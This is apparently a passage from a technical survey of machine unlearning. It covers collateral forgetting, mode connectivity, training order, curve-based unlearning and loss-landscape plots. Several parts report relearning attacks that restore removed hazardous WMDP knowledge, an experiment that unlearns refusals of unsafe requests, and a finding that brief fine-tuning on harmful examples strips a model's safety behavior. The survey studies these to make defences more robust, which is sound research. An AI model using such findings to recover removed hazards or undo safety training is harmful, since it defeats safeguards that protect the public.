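If forget and retain data share directions in parameter space, unlearning should do most harm to the retained examples that most resemble the forget set. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for gradient ascent on a single example $x_f$ in linear regression. Compared with retraining, the expected squared error on a retained example $x_q$ rises by approximately

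$$k\,(x_q\cdot x_f)^2,$$

where $k$ is the same for every $x_q$. They call the effect localized collateral forgetting. It also appeared when they removed the digit 9 from a network trained on handwritten digits: the more similar the network's internal features for another digit were to those for 9, the more accuracy that digit lost.

Their main experiment deleted half of the "couch" images in CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-56. The table gives accuracy as an average over five runs.

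| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Forgotten couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 94.1% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |
| Local teacher distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% |

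Gradient ascent barely distinguished the couches it was supposed to remove from those it was supposed to keep. The average over all retained images hides this because only 0.5% of those images are couches. Influence unlearning, which estimates the forget set's effect on the weights and subtracts it, has the same fault, though it looks nearly perfect on the average.

Fine-tuning on retain data repairs some of the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyzed logistic regression with more weights than examples, trained on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. As weight decay goes to zero, the model comes to agree with the retrained model on every retained training example, but it may disagree on new inputs. If a new input is a combination of retained inputs plus a combination $x_F$ of forget inputs, the model's score for it differs from the retrained model's by $-\theta_{rt}\cdot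 x_F$. In the two-weight model, a new input $(0.8,0.6)$ would score 0.35 instead of 0.8.

The retain data determine the weights only along directions that the retained inputs span. The model keeps what it learned from the random labels along the rest of the forget directions, and fine-tuning on retain data alone cannot change this, as in the two-weight model. This lasting part of the edit keeps the forget examples removed, but it also keeps the model's predictions on similar new examples damaged.

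Dolgova and Stich's remedy, local teacher distillation, replaces the random labels with predictions from a small network trained on the retained images most similar to the forget set. Forget accuracy was then 53.4%, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model. When the small network trained on randomly chosen retained images instead, forget accuracy dropped to 20.0%. Accurately estimating how retraining would affect the forgotten couches therefore depended on data similar to them.

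### What one kind of overlap implies about another

Similar data, aligned gradients, shared weights and overlapping low-loss regions are four different things, and only some inferences between them are valid.

If a forget example duplicates a retained example, including its label, the two have the same loss at every point in parameter space, so any model that fits one fits the other. Near-duplicates with the same label have almost the same loss if the network's output changes smoothly with its input, but two nearly identical photographs with different labels pull the weights in opposite directions. A correlated region does not show that the forget and retain sets are related, because one exists even if they are unrelated.

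Gradients that use separate weights are always perpendicular, but gradients that share weights can be too, such as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Fisher scores square each component and so lose the sign that distinguishes these two gradients. A network with almost no forget-only weights may therefore still allow selective forgetting through coordinated changes to many shared weights. However, the data cannot be removed from such a network just by resetting the forget-only weights.

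The gradient cosine is local, and it usually compares only the average gradients of the two sets. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* shows that an average can hide changes in individual examples. The researchers first raised the loss on the forget set, then trained on closely related retained examples to repair the damage. At each step they removed the part of the update that lay along the average forget gradient. The average forget loss stayed steady, but accuracy on the forget set climbed. The loss on forget examples that resembled the retained ones fell almost to zero, while the loss on the others rose enough to keep the average steady. Penalizing changes in the whole distribution of forget losses, not just the mean, kept most forget examples from returning to low loss.

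## Paths between original, unlearned and retrained models

Two models can both fit the retain set but lie in separate parts of the retain region, with a ridge of high loss between them. Cheng and Amiri looked for such ridges by testing networks along paths between models. A smooth path means different things depending on whether it joins two unlearned models, an unlearned model and the original, or an unlearned model and a retrained one.

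### Two conditions on one path

Cheng and Amiri's condition for a path between two unlearned models is that the retain loss never rises above the weighted average of its values at the two ends, and the forget loss never falls below the weighted average of its own end values. The retain condition alone is not enough, because a path can meet it by passing through the correlated region.

A straight line between two models that miss the forget target can cross the forget region, as in the two-weight model where the retain input is $(1,0)$, the forget input is $(0.6,0.8)$ and both have target 1. The weights $(1,-0.75)$ predict 0 for the forget example, and the weights $(1,1.75)$ predict 2. Both models fit the retain example exactly and miss the forget target by 1. Halfway between them is the original model, $(1,0.5)$, which fits both examples. The retain loss is zero along the whole line, so the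 crossing is visible only in the forget loss.

Adding weights would not let a path avoid that region, since any continuous path from a prediction of 0 to a prediction of 2 passes through 1. Classifiers are less constrained, because a network's label for a photograph can change from cat to dog without ever being airplane.

The two conditions conflict when forget and retain data are closely related. If the forget and retain losses were equal everywhere, both conditions could hold only if that shared loss matched the weighted average at every point. Real paths rarely satisfy both conditions perfectly, so Cheng and Amiri measure how far a path departs from them.

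### Training a curve

Cheng and Amiri tested straight lines and quadratic curves of the form

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)\big[(1-t)\theta_1+t\,\theta_{12}\big]+t\big[(1-t)\theta_{12}+t\,\theta_2\big].$$

They call $\theta_{12}$ the midpoint. It is a full set of network weights that bends the curve towards itself, and training changes only $\theta_{12}$. The curve does not normally pass through $\theta_{12}$. At $t=1/2$ the curve is at $\tfrac14\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_{12}+\tfrac14\theta_2$.

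Each training step picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, builds the network $\phi(t)$ and computes its loss on a batch of data. The gradient with respect to the midpoint is $2t(1-t)\nabla L(\phi(t))$, so points near the middle of the curve affect the midpoint most. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) uses this procedure and starts the midpoint at the average of the two ends. The curve therefore starts as a straight line and bends only where bending lowers the loss.

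A true average over the curve would give equal lengths equal weight, but those weights change with the midpoint and are generally too hard to compute. Garipov and colleagues therefore proposed drawing $t$ uniformly. Either way, training lowers an average of the loss along the curve, so a narrow barrier can remain.

In their appendix, Cheng and Amiri write the loss as $L$ and don't specify how the forget set enters it. If training the midpoint also raises the forget loss, the training amounts to another round of unlearning, and a smooth curve partly reflects that extra training. A straight line avoids this ambiguity because it involves no training.

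### Benchmarks and barrier measures

Cheng and Amiri used three benchmarks in their language-model experiments. TOFU contains questions about fictional authors, MUSE tests recall of books and news articles, and WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, of which they used the ones about cybersecurity. The unlearning methods they applied were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, its simplified version SimNPO, and RMU, which disrupts a network's internal activations on the forget data.

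They also tested classifiers of photographs, of drug interactions described in medical text, and of statements about pairs of images. On these classifiers they used gradient ascent, random relabeling, SalUn and Bad Teaching. SalUn also relabels, but updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. Bad Teaching trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set.

They evaluated 16 evenly spaced points on each path. For a score $f$ that rises as the removed data return, the maximum and mean barriers are

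$$B_{\max}=\max_{0\le t\le1}f(t)-\max\{f(0),f(1)\},$$
$$B_{\text{mean}}=\int_0^1\max\big(f(t)-\max\{f(0),f(1)\},\,0\big)\,dt.$$

If a path rises 10 points above its worse end for a fifth of its length and nowhere else, its maximum barrier is 10 and its mean barrier is 2. Cheng and Amiri average the barriers over the forget-set metrics because retain scores hardly varied on most paths. Higher scores are better on some forget-set metrics, including TOFU's forget quality, which compares the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's. Cheng and Amiri do not say whether they reverse these metrics first.

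Because both measures start from the worse endpoint, a barrier can be small just because one endpoint is bad. If two models each recall 5% of the removed text and recall peaks at 23% on the path between them, the maximum barrier is 18 percentage points. If both endpoints still recall 90%, the barrier cannot exceed 10 points, since recall cannot exceed 100%.

### Smoother paths between worse models

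Barriers shrank as the model or the forget set grew:

| Model | Max. barrier, 1% forget set | Max. barrier, 5% forget set | Max. barrier, 10% forget set | Mean barrier, 1% forget set | Mean barrier, 5% forget set | Mean barrier, 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 18.1 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3B | 9.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 8B | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

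Unlearning quality worsened at the same time, and Cheng and Amiri conclude that removing more knowledge from larger models is harder. Much of this pattern could come from the barrier measure itself, because there is little room for a rise along the path between models that have forgotten little.

Noise could also contribute. TOFU has 4,000 questions, so a 1% forget set contains 40, and one question can move an average score by up to 2.5 percentage points. The maximum over many noisy points tends to overestimate the true maximum, especially for the smallest forget set.

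Cheng and Amiri also propose using the barrier to indicate how hard a forget set is to remove. The maximum barrier was 18.5 for a set chosen to be hard, 18.1 for the default and 10.3 for an easy one. But in the table, the models that unlearned worst had the smallest barriers, so barriers can indicate difficulty only among models that have forgotten about equally well.

### From one unlearned model to another

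Paths between models that differed only in random seed were fairly smooth, with a maximum barrier of 3.0 and a mean of 1.2. NPO and SimNPO gave smooth curves on MUSE, and every model along them forgot well and kept the knowledge it was meant to retain. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes gave smooth curves too, but the models they connected had unlearned poorly.

One would expect smoothness here even if unlearning had no special geometry, because both models start from the same fully trained network. The forget side of the condition is more informative because it rules out two models moving away from the original in opposite directions.

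The choice of forget examples may matter little. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compared language models unlearned on the full forget set with models unlearned on a coreset, a small subset of that set. Unlearning effectiveness stayed roughly constant along the straight line between the two models' weights, most clearly when the coreset was 5% or 10% of the forget set.

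Mixing training regimes produced larger barriers. A curriculum presents examples in a chosen order, and second-order training uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient.

| Endpoints | Maximum barrier | Mean barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Both with a curriculum | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Both second-order | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| One with a curriculum, one without | 8.8 | 2.0 |
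| One first-order, one second-order | 8.1 | 1.8 |

Cheng and Amiri infer that the mixed pairs probably lie in separate, disconnected basins. A barrier on one curve is weak evidence of disconnection, because training may have failed to find a better curve. For Bad Teaching, the straight line was smooth, but the search found no good quadratic curve. A straight line is itself a quadratic curve, so the search missed a good one.

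Their classifier results are also evidence against a general rule. A straight line smoothly connected the models produced by gradient ascent with and without a curriculum, while random relabeling and SalUn needed a curve. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and Amiri had concluded that models trained with fundamentally different optimization techniques can reach the same low-loss region.

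Paths between models unlearned with different methods are harder to interpret. On MUSE's book data, the gradient ascent model connected smoothly to every other method's model on forget-set recall. Cheng and Amiri take this as a sign that all the methods handle forget data similarly. But gradient ascent does nothing to protect retained knowledge, and a network too damaged to answer questions also recalls nothing. Mixing such a network's weights with another's could keep recall low even if the two methods handle forget data differently.

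Performance along a path can be stable on one measure and vary widely on another. With RMU on MUSE's news data, recall of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set barely changed along the curve, while the privacy leakage score swung between −100 and +100. This score uses membership inference, and zero is ideal. If it varies continuously, some models on the curve must score close to zero, but recall can't be used to find them. With Bad Teaching on the drug-interaction data, forget accuracy was stable while retain and test accuracy varied substantially.

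### From the original model to an unlearned one

Networks near the start of the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one behaved much like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only past a threshold. On MUSE, verbatim recall of the removed text fell before knowledge of its content did. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppression followed by deeper unlearning.

However, position on the line does not measure time, and the unlearning run may not have followed the line. One would also expect a threshold near a minimum. If the forget loss is quadratic and the original model sits at its lowest point, the loss halfway along the line has risen by only a quarter of its total increase. The network's answers then change only when another answer becomes more likely.

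Verbatim recall can collapse before one-word answers do, even if one gradual change affects both, because reproducing a passage requires getting every word right. If a network gives each correct word a probability of 99%, it reproduces a 50-word passage intact about 61% of the time. At 95% per word, this drops to 8%, while a one-word answer is still right 95% of the time.

Such a line has no bump but still fails the two-sided condition, because its forget loss stays below the weighted average for most of the way. The retain loss is therefore the informative one for this pair. The threshold also matters for relearning, because if forgetting appeared only in the last fifth of the line, moving a fifth of the way back would undo it.

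Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, give another reason to distrust a model that remains connected to the original. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which contained a small box whose position revealed the class, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The fine-tuned model classified 75.7% of test images without boxes correctly, but it still relied on the box when one was present. When they kept the box and replaced the picture behind it, the model gave the class that the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

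In a companion experiment, fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate usually left the network connected to the original by a straight line, and the network still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, which Lubana and colleagues designed to create a barrier, cut the 83.4% to 8.8%, about chance level. Accuracy without boxes was 74.1%.

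Unlearning is a close parallel, although relying on a box differs from remembering particular examples. A network can change its answers on the fine-tuning data and still keep the features that produced its old answers. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same association in image classifiers, where models connected to the original by a straight path without a barrier often also relearned easily.

### Averages of connected unlearned models

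Connection between unlearned models has a different meaning, because a path between them can stay outside the forget region. Cheng and Amiri used such paths to build a new model. They took three evenly spaced models on the curve and averaged their weights with those of the two ends. If the five points are at $t=0,\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34,1$, the result is

$$\bar\theta=0.375\,\theta_1+0.25\,\theta_{12}+0.375\,\theta_2.$$

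On WMDP, averaging lowered accuracy on the forget set from 24.1% for NPO to 21.5%. This is not a clear improvement, since guessing among four answers would score 25%.

To test relearning, Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned both models on general Wikipedia text rather than the data they had removed. Forgetting deteriorated quickly in the ordinary NPO model but held up much better in the averaged one. They attribute the difference to a smoother loss surface around the averaged model.

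The average may be more resistant because averaging cancels differences between the runs and keeps the change they have in common. Greater distance from the original is probably not the reason. The distance from the original to an average of several models is at most the average of their distances, so $\bar\theta$ can be unusually far away only if the midpoint $\theta_{12}$ is. The resistance could also come from more training, since the average uses two unlearning runs and a curve search. Giving ordinary NPO the same amount of computation would test this.

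These results are compatible with the view that a connection to the original model is a warning sign. A line from an unlearned model to the original leads into the forget region, and if the retain loss stays low along that line, there is no retain-loss barrier to prevent the model from returning. A smooth path between unlearned models shows only that the models along it have also forgotten, and those models may still be connected to the original.

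### From a retrained model to an unlearned one

On TOFU, the forgetting measures did not change smoothly along the straight path between most unlearned models and a retrained model, even when the two models were equally useful on other questions. NPO was the only method that connected smoothly. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most methods work by a different mechanism from retraining, but that NPO's mechanism resembles it.

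Paths between models provide stronger evidence of difference than of resemblance. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after reordering their hidden units. They prove this for a simple network and support it with experiments on larger ones. They leave open whether connected models can also use different mechanisms. In linear regression, for example, every point on the straight line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two rely on different inputs. NPO's smooth path is therefore consistent with the unlearned model resembling a retrained one, but doesn't establish that it does.

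The negative result also needs a baseline. Lubana and colleagues compare models that minimize the same loss, but retraining and unlearning treat the forget set differently. Cheng and Amiri do not compare two models retrained with different seeds, so it is unclear how much of a barrier comes from unlearning.

### Whether retraining gives a single target

Retraining with a different seed gives a different point in parameter space, so retraining defines at best a single target behavior. Even that is doubtful when developers train a model in stages, because the order of the stages affects what it learns. Language models often train first on general text, then on instructions, then on specialized data.

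Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied what this means for local unlearning, which uses only gradients from the forget set. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Apply the same gradient ascent to both, with step size $\eta$ and $k$ forget examples whose inputs form the rows of $X_U$. The difference between their weights after $t$ steps is

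$$\Delta\theta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^t\Delta\theta_0.$$

Differences between the models grow exponentially along the forget inputs and stay the same at right angles to them. With one forget input of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, the gap along that input grows by 20% per step and is 38 times as large after 20 steps. The models' predictions on new data also move apart, so eventually at most one of the models can be close to any given retrained model.

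The growth does not depend on what caused the initial gap, which could be a different random seed or a different order of stages. Each training order could have its own retrained model, made by repeating that order without the forget set. Comparing each unlearned model with its own retrained model would be fairer, but the two unlearned models would still drift apart without limit while the retrained ones stayed fixed.

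Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets in sequence: instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set, and they came first, second, third or fourth in the sequence. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when they had come first, 7.2 when second, 8.2 when third and 2.9 when fourth.

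In 13 of the 15 reported combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. One possible reason is that a model just trained on the forget set is close to a minimum of the loss on that set, where gradients are small. For the largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two wordings of the same response and then unlearned one of them. In four of six training orders, only the unlearned wording became less likely, while in the other two both did.

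These results exclude methods that train on retain data, and such training could make models with different histories behave more alike. The results show that, for a model trained in stages, "the retrained model" is an incomplete standard unless the comparison specifies the order of the stages. A barrier to one retrained model does not rule out a smooth path to another.

### Searching a curve for a better unlearned model

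Curves can also serve as an unlearning method. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, start with the original model $\theta_o$ and a first unlearned model $\theta_p$, which any existing method can supply. They join the two by a quadratic Bézier curve, the same type that Cheng and Amiri used:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_o+2t(1-t)\theta_c+t^2\theta_p.$$

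They train only the control point $\theta_c$, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,1)}\big[L_r(\phi(t))-\beta L_f(\phi(t))\big].$$

This is gradient difference applied along a whole curve, with $\beta$ setting the weight on forgetting.

A mask limits which weights of the control point can change. For each weight tensor, such as the weights of one convolutional layer, Shi and Wang divide the length of the loss gradient by the number of weights. They exclude the 10% of tensors with the highest values for retain loss, then keep those in the top 50% for forget loss. Because the mask includes or excludes whole tensors, training can skip the gradients of the excluded ones. In a preliminary test that kept only the top 10%, this made training about 75% faster. A random mask of the same size lowered retain accuracy at the middle of the curve by 3.4 percentage points.

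The adaptive version chooses $\beta$ during training, setting it to 0 once forget accuracy reaches its target and otherwise to 0.1 or 0.5. The smaller value is intended for when performance on the retain set has degraded more. As printed, the rule for 0.1 can never apply while retain accuracy is below its target, so an absolute value seems to be missing. For randomly chosen forget data, the target forget accuracy is the original model's accuracy on validation images, so no retrained model is needed. When the forget set is a whole class, the target is zero.

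Shi and Wang always found the best model between $t=0.75$ and $t=1$. At $t=0.75$, the weights are 6.25% original model, 37.5% control point and 56.25% first unlearned model. They define the effective unlearning region as the part of the curve where models come closer to the target accuracies than $\theta_p$ does. This region covered a substantial part of the curve, so a user can choose stronger forgetting or better accuracy without training again. Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 improved the best model but shortened the region.

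In the main test, PreResNet-110, a deep image classifier, had to unlearn a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The retrained model misclassified 10.54% of the forget set. The average gap in the table is the mean difference, in percentage points, from the retrained model in forget error, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership-inference score. NegTV subtracts a task vector, and SFRon adjusts its updates to the curvature of the retain loss.

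| Method for the first model | Forget error, first model | Forget error, curve model | Average gap, first model | Average gap, curve model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.42% | 5.62% | 6.57 | 3.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.06% | 3.84% | 7.31 | 3.45 |
| Random relabeling | 4.14% | 10.54% | 2.70 | 1.46 |
| NegGrad+ | 7.03% | 10.29% | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| NegTV | 2.36% | 8.11% | 6.10 | 3.30 |
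| SalUn | 6.67% | 10.49% | 5.99 | 3.68 |
| SFRon | 14.07% | 8.82% | 4.65 | 2.57 |

The curve roughly halved the average gap. Starting from NegGrad+, it took 6.8 minutes, compared with 105.7 minutes for retraining. For removing a whole class from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100, the gap was only 0.07. Tiny-ImageNet was harder. With a random 10% of the data removed, the gap was 5.67 and retain accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 99.5% for the retrained model.

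### Where the improvement comes from

Models on the curve often forget more than the models at either end. Retain-only fine-tuning left error on the forget set at 0.42%, but a model on the curve reached 5.62%. The extra forgetting comes from the control point, which is trained directly on the forget set. The method is therefore closer to a second round of unlearning, mixed with the first model, than to a search for models that already lay between the two ends.

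The shape of the path seems to matter little. Two straight segments that meet at a trained control point gave an average gap of 1.03, almost the same as the curve's 1.00. Shi and Wang also checked whether the best checkpoint from an ordinary unlearning run would do as well as the curve. For random relabeling that had gone too far, the best checkpoint had an average gap of 1.04 across three accuracy measures, while the curve reached 0.43. Training the first unlearned model further on the curve's objective would be a closer control.

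On the straight line between the original and the first unlearned model, the best model was always the first unlearned model. Shi and Wang say this is because a straight line cannot avoid loss barriers. But they tested models unlearned by fine-tuning, random relabeling and gradient ascent, all of which had forgotten too little. If forgetting increases steadily along the line, the first unlearned model would be the best point even without a barrier.

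Shi and Wang also argue that a single model can't be best for every forget example, because different examples need different stopping times. If the best epoch for each of 100 examples were drawn independently and uniformly from ten, it would take about $3\times10^{99}$ models to have a 95% chance of finding one that suited them all. They acknowledge that real stopping times are probably correlated. A curve offers more models to choose from, but the user still has to deploy just one. The calculation does not show that any model on the curve suits every example.

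### A low-loss curve and the way back

If every model on a curve from the original to the unlearned model has retain loss below $\varepsilon_r$, the two models lie in the same connected part of the retain region. Showing this requires checking the loss at closely spaced points along the curve, because Shi and Wang's training controls only the average loss over the curve and trades retain loss against forget loss. They report no relearning test, so it is unknown how well the models on their curves resist relearning.

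Such a curve shows that a return without loss of retained knowledge is possible, but not that training will make it. At the unlearned end, the curve sets off towards the control point, in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_p$, which may differ greatly from the return direction $\theta_o-\theta_p$. A small step of retain-only fine-tuning has a component along the curve only if

$$-\nabla L_r(\theta_p)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_p)>0.$$

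As on a straight path, if the retain loss is flat along the curve, the first gradient step has no component along it. If the loss falls towards the original model, the component in that direction is positive, but the step also has components in many other directions and will normally leave the curve.

Low-loss curves are also too common to explain why some models relearn and others don't. Lubana and colleagues show that, with enough weights, a low-loss path exists between any two models that fit the same data, even if they use different mechanisms. In their experiments, quadratic curves joined networks that relied on the box to networks that ignored it, although straight lines did not. The original and retrained models both fit the retain set, so the same argument applies to them. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, however, many unlearned classifiers relearned the forget images from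 retain data alone, while retrained ones did not.

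## What pictures of the loss surface show about unlearned models

A loss-surface plot shows the loss over a two-dimensional slice of parameter space, whereas a path between two models shows it only along a line or curve. The plot therefore also shows how steeply the loss changes to either side of such a path. Researchers have used these plots to argue that a flat surface around an unlearned model makes the removed data harder to restore.

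### How to draw a loss surface

The usual method comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*:

1. Choose a center $\theta_c$, normally the trained model.
2. Draw two random directions $d$ and $e$, with one Gaussian number for each weight.
3. Rescale both directions to suit the sizes of the model's weights.
4. Compute the loss at $\theta_c+\alpha d+\beta e$ over a grid of values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and plot it as height or as contours.

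A grid of 51 by 51 points requires 2,601 loss computations, each on a slightly different network.

Rescaling matters because networks that compute the same thing can have weights of very different sizes. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another gives the same output with weights of 10 and 0.1 as with weights of 1 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the second weight doubles the output with the first pair ($10\times0.2=2$) but raises it by only 10% with the second pair ($1\times1.1=1.1$). Without rescaling, a plot would make the loss look much sharper around the network with weights of 10 and 0.1.

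Li and colleagues correct for this with filter normalization. A filter is the group of weights that produces one unit's output, or one channel's in a convolutional network. If $d_{i,j}$ is the part of the direction that belongs to filter $j$ of layer $i$, they replace it with

$$d_{i,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{i,j}}{\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{i,j}\rVert.$$

Each filter then changes in proportion to its own size.

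They demonstrated the problem with a small image classifier trained on batches of either 128 or 8,192 images. Without weight decay, the loss looked wide around the small-batch network and sharp around the large-batch one. Adding weight decay reversed this, although the small-batch network generalized better in both cases. The apparent sharpness depended mostly on the size of the weights. With filter normalization, the sharper minima had higher test error.

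*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that this correction controls the weights but not the layers' outputs, which can still grow explosively in some networks.

A slice also hides curvature. The curvature in a random slice is a weighted average of the curvatures in the full space, so a dip or ridge in the plot is real, but a smooth bowl only means that the average is upward. Li and colleagues checked their plots by computing the largest and smallest curvatures at each point. Areas that looked convex had almost no downward curvature, so their plots of image classifiers hid little of it.

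### A plane through three models

Plotting the loss along random directions shows the surroundings of a single model. To show where three models lie relative to one another, one can plot the loss on the plane that contains them, as Garipov and colleagues did for independently trained networks. For unlearning, the natural three are the original model $\theta_o$, the unlearned model $\theta_u$ and the relearned model $\theta_{\text{rec}}$.

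Put the unlearned model at the center and let the horizontal axis follow the return direction $v=\theta_o-\theta_u$. The vertical axis is whatever remains of the relearning movement $r=\theta_{\text{rec}}-\theta_u$ after removing its horizontal part:

$$e_1=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad e_2=\frac{r-\langle r,e_1\rangle e_1}{\lVert r-\langle r,e_1\rangle e_1\rVert}.$$

Each grid point $(x,y)$ represents the network with weights $\theta_u+xe_1+ye_2$. The unlearned model is at $(0,0)$, the original at $(\lVert v\rVert,0)$ and the relearned model at $(\langle r,e_1\rangle,\langle r,e_2\rangle)$.

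In the two-weight model, unlearning moved the weights from $(1,0.5)$ to $(0.4,-0.3)$, and retain training then moved them to $(1,-0.3)$. On the new axes, the original model is at $(1,0)$ and the relearned model is at $(0.36,0.48)$. The relearned model's horizontal coordinate is the inner product that FedCARE uses to define rollback, divided by the length of $v$, so the plot shows both the return and the sideways movement. Plotting the retain and forget losses over this plane would show whether the original and relearned models lie in the same valley.

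Any convenient point can serve as the center of the plane. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) uses the mean of the three models and makes the grid wide enough to contain them all.

The plane contains the three models but not necessarily the route that training took between them. To show the route, Li and colleagues subtract the final weights from those saved after each epoch, then use principal component analysis to find the two directions with the most variation, which become the axes. These captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in their training runs. When one axis instead joined the start of the route to its end and the other was random, the route looked deceptively straight because the random axis captured almost none of the sideways movement.

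### Forget and retain surfaces around a language model

In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues used NPO to remove the biology portion of WMDP's hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They plotted the forget and retain losses around the original model, the NPO model and five variants trained to have a smoother forget loss.

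The retain surfaces all looked similar. On the forget set, NPO raised the loss at the center, but the loss changed sharply nearby. The smoothed variants also had high forget loss at the center, but it changed much more gradually around that point. Fan and colleagues conclude that robustness to relearning is closely tied to the smoothness of the forget loss.

The directions were Gaussian vectors, and the paper mentions no filter normalization. This probably matters little here, because every model started from the same original and went through only 125 unlearning steps, so its weights should have stayed nearly the same size.

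Similar retain surfaces don't show that the original and unlearned models share a basin, because each plot has its own center and random axes, and neither model appears in the other's plot. They also don't show that unlearning left other abilities intact. The NPO model scored 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas a model unlearned with RMU from the same original scored 57%. NPO therefore probably lowered the model's MMLU score by at least 13 percentage points, a drop that was not visible in the loss on Wikipedia text.

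### What a random slice misses

In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.000012 for a model with 7 billion weights. A step in a random direction would have to be roughly 84,000 times as long as the distance between the unlearned and original models to move the weights that far toward the original. A plot of the loss along random directions can therefore look flat everywhere even when a short, steep path back to the original model exists outside the plotted slice.

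Suppose the forget loss of a model with $n$ parameters has a curvature of 1,000 along the return direction and none in any other. Along a typical random direction, its curvature is $1{,}000/n$, or about 0.00000014, which is too small to see in a plot. Random slices measure curvature averaged over all directions, so the gentler surfaces of the smoothed models suggest a broad change around them but don't show the loss in the directions that relearning follows.

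Those directions can be very different from random ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared them in models of 7 to 8 billion weights, counting each benchmark answer as right or wrong. Along random directions, the scores stayed constant over a wide region and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions cause no loss of safety when noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to each weight. Along the most damaging direction they found, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

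Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to the version its developers trained further looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset gave a narrower, steeper surface. After only ten steps on harmful examples, safety declined rapidly along the fine-tuning direction, while the model kept its abilities in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its safety behavior was easy to remove even though it was stable in nearly all random slices.

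The flat floor and abrupt edge come partly from scoring answers as right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found a smooth, continuous surface when they used scores based on the probabilities of answers. The loss can therefore slope even where a plot of accuracy is flat.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness can be defined without a picture. It is the largest rise in a loss $J$ within a distance $\rho$ of the model:

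$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}J(\theta+\delta)-J(\theta).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, trains a model to have a low loss throughout this neighborhood. Foret and colleagues developed it in 2020 to improve generalization. In Fan and colleagues' version for unlearning, $J_f$ is an unlearning loss such as NPO's, which is low when the model has forgotten (the opposite of the forget loss $L_f$). With $\lambda$ setting the weight on the retain loss, the objective is

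$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}J_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum plays the part of a relearning attack, which searches for a small change of weights that undoes the forgetting. Solving it exactly would be expensive, so SAM uses the gradient to approximate the worst change:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla J_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla J_f(\theta)\rVert}.$$

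At each step the algorithm computes the forget gradient at $\theta+\delta^*$, then applies it to the weights at $\theta$ along with the ordinary retain gradient. To first order, the forget update amounts to minimizing $J_f+\rho\lVert\nabla J_f\rVert$. With $\rho=0.01$ and a gradient of length 20, for example, the penalty term is 0.2.

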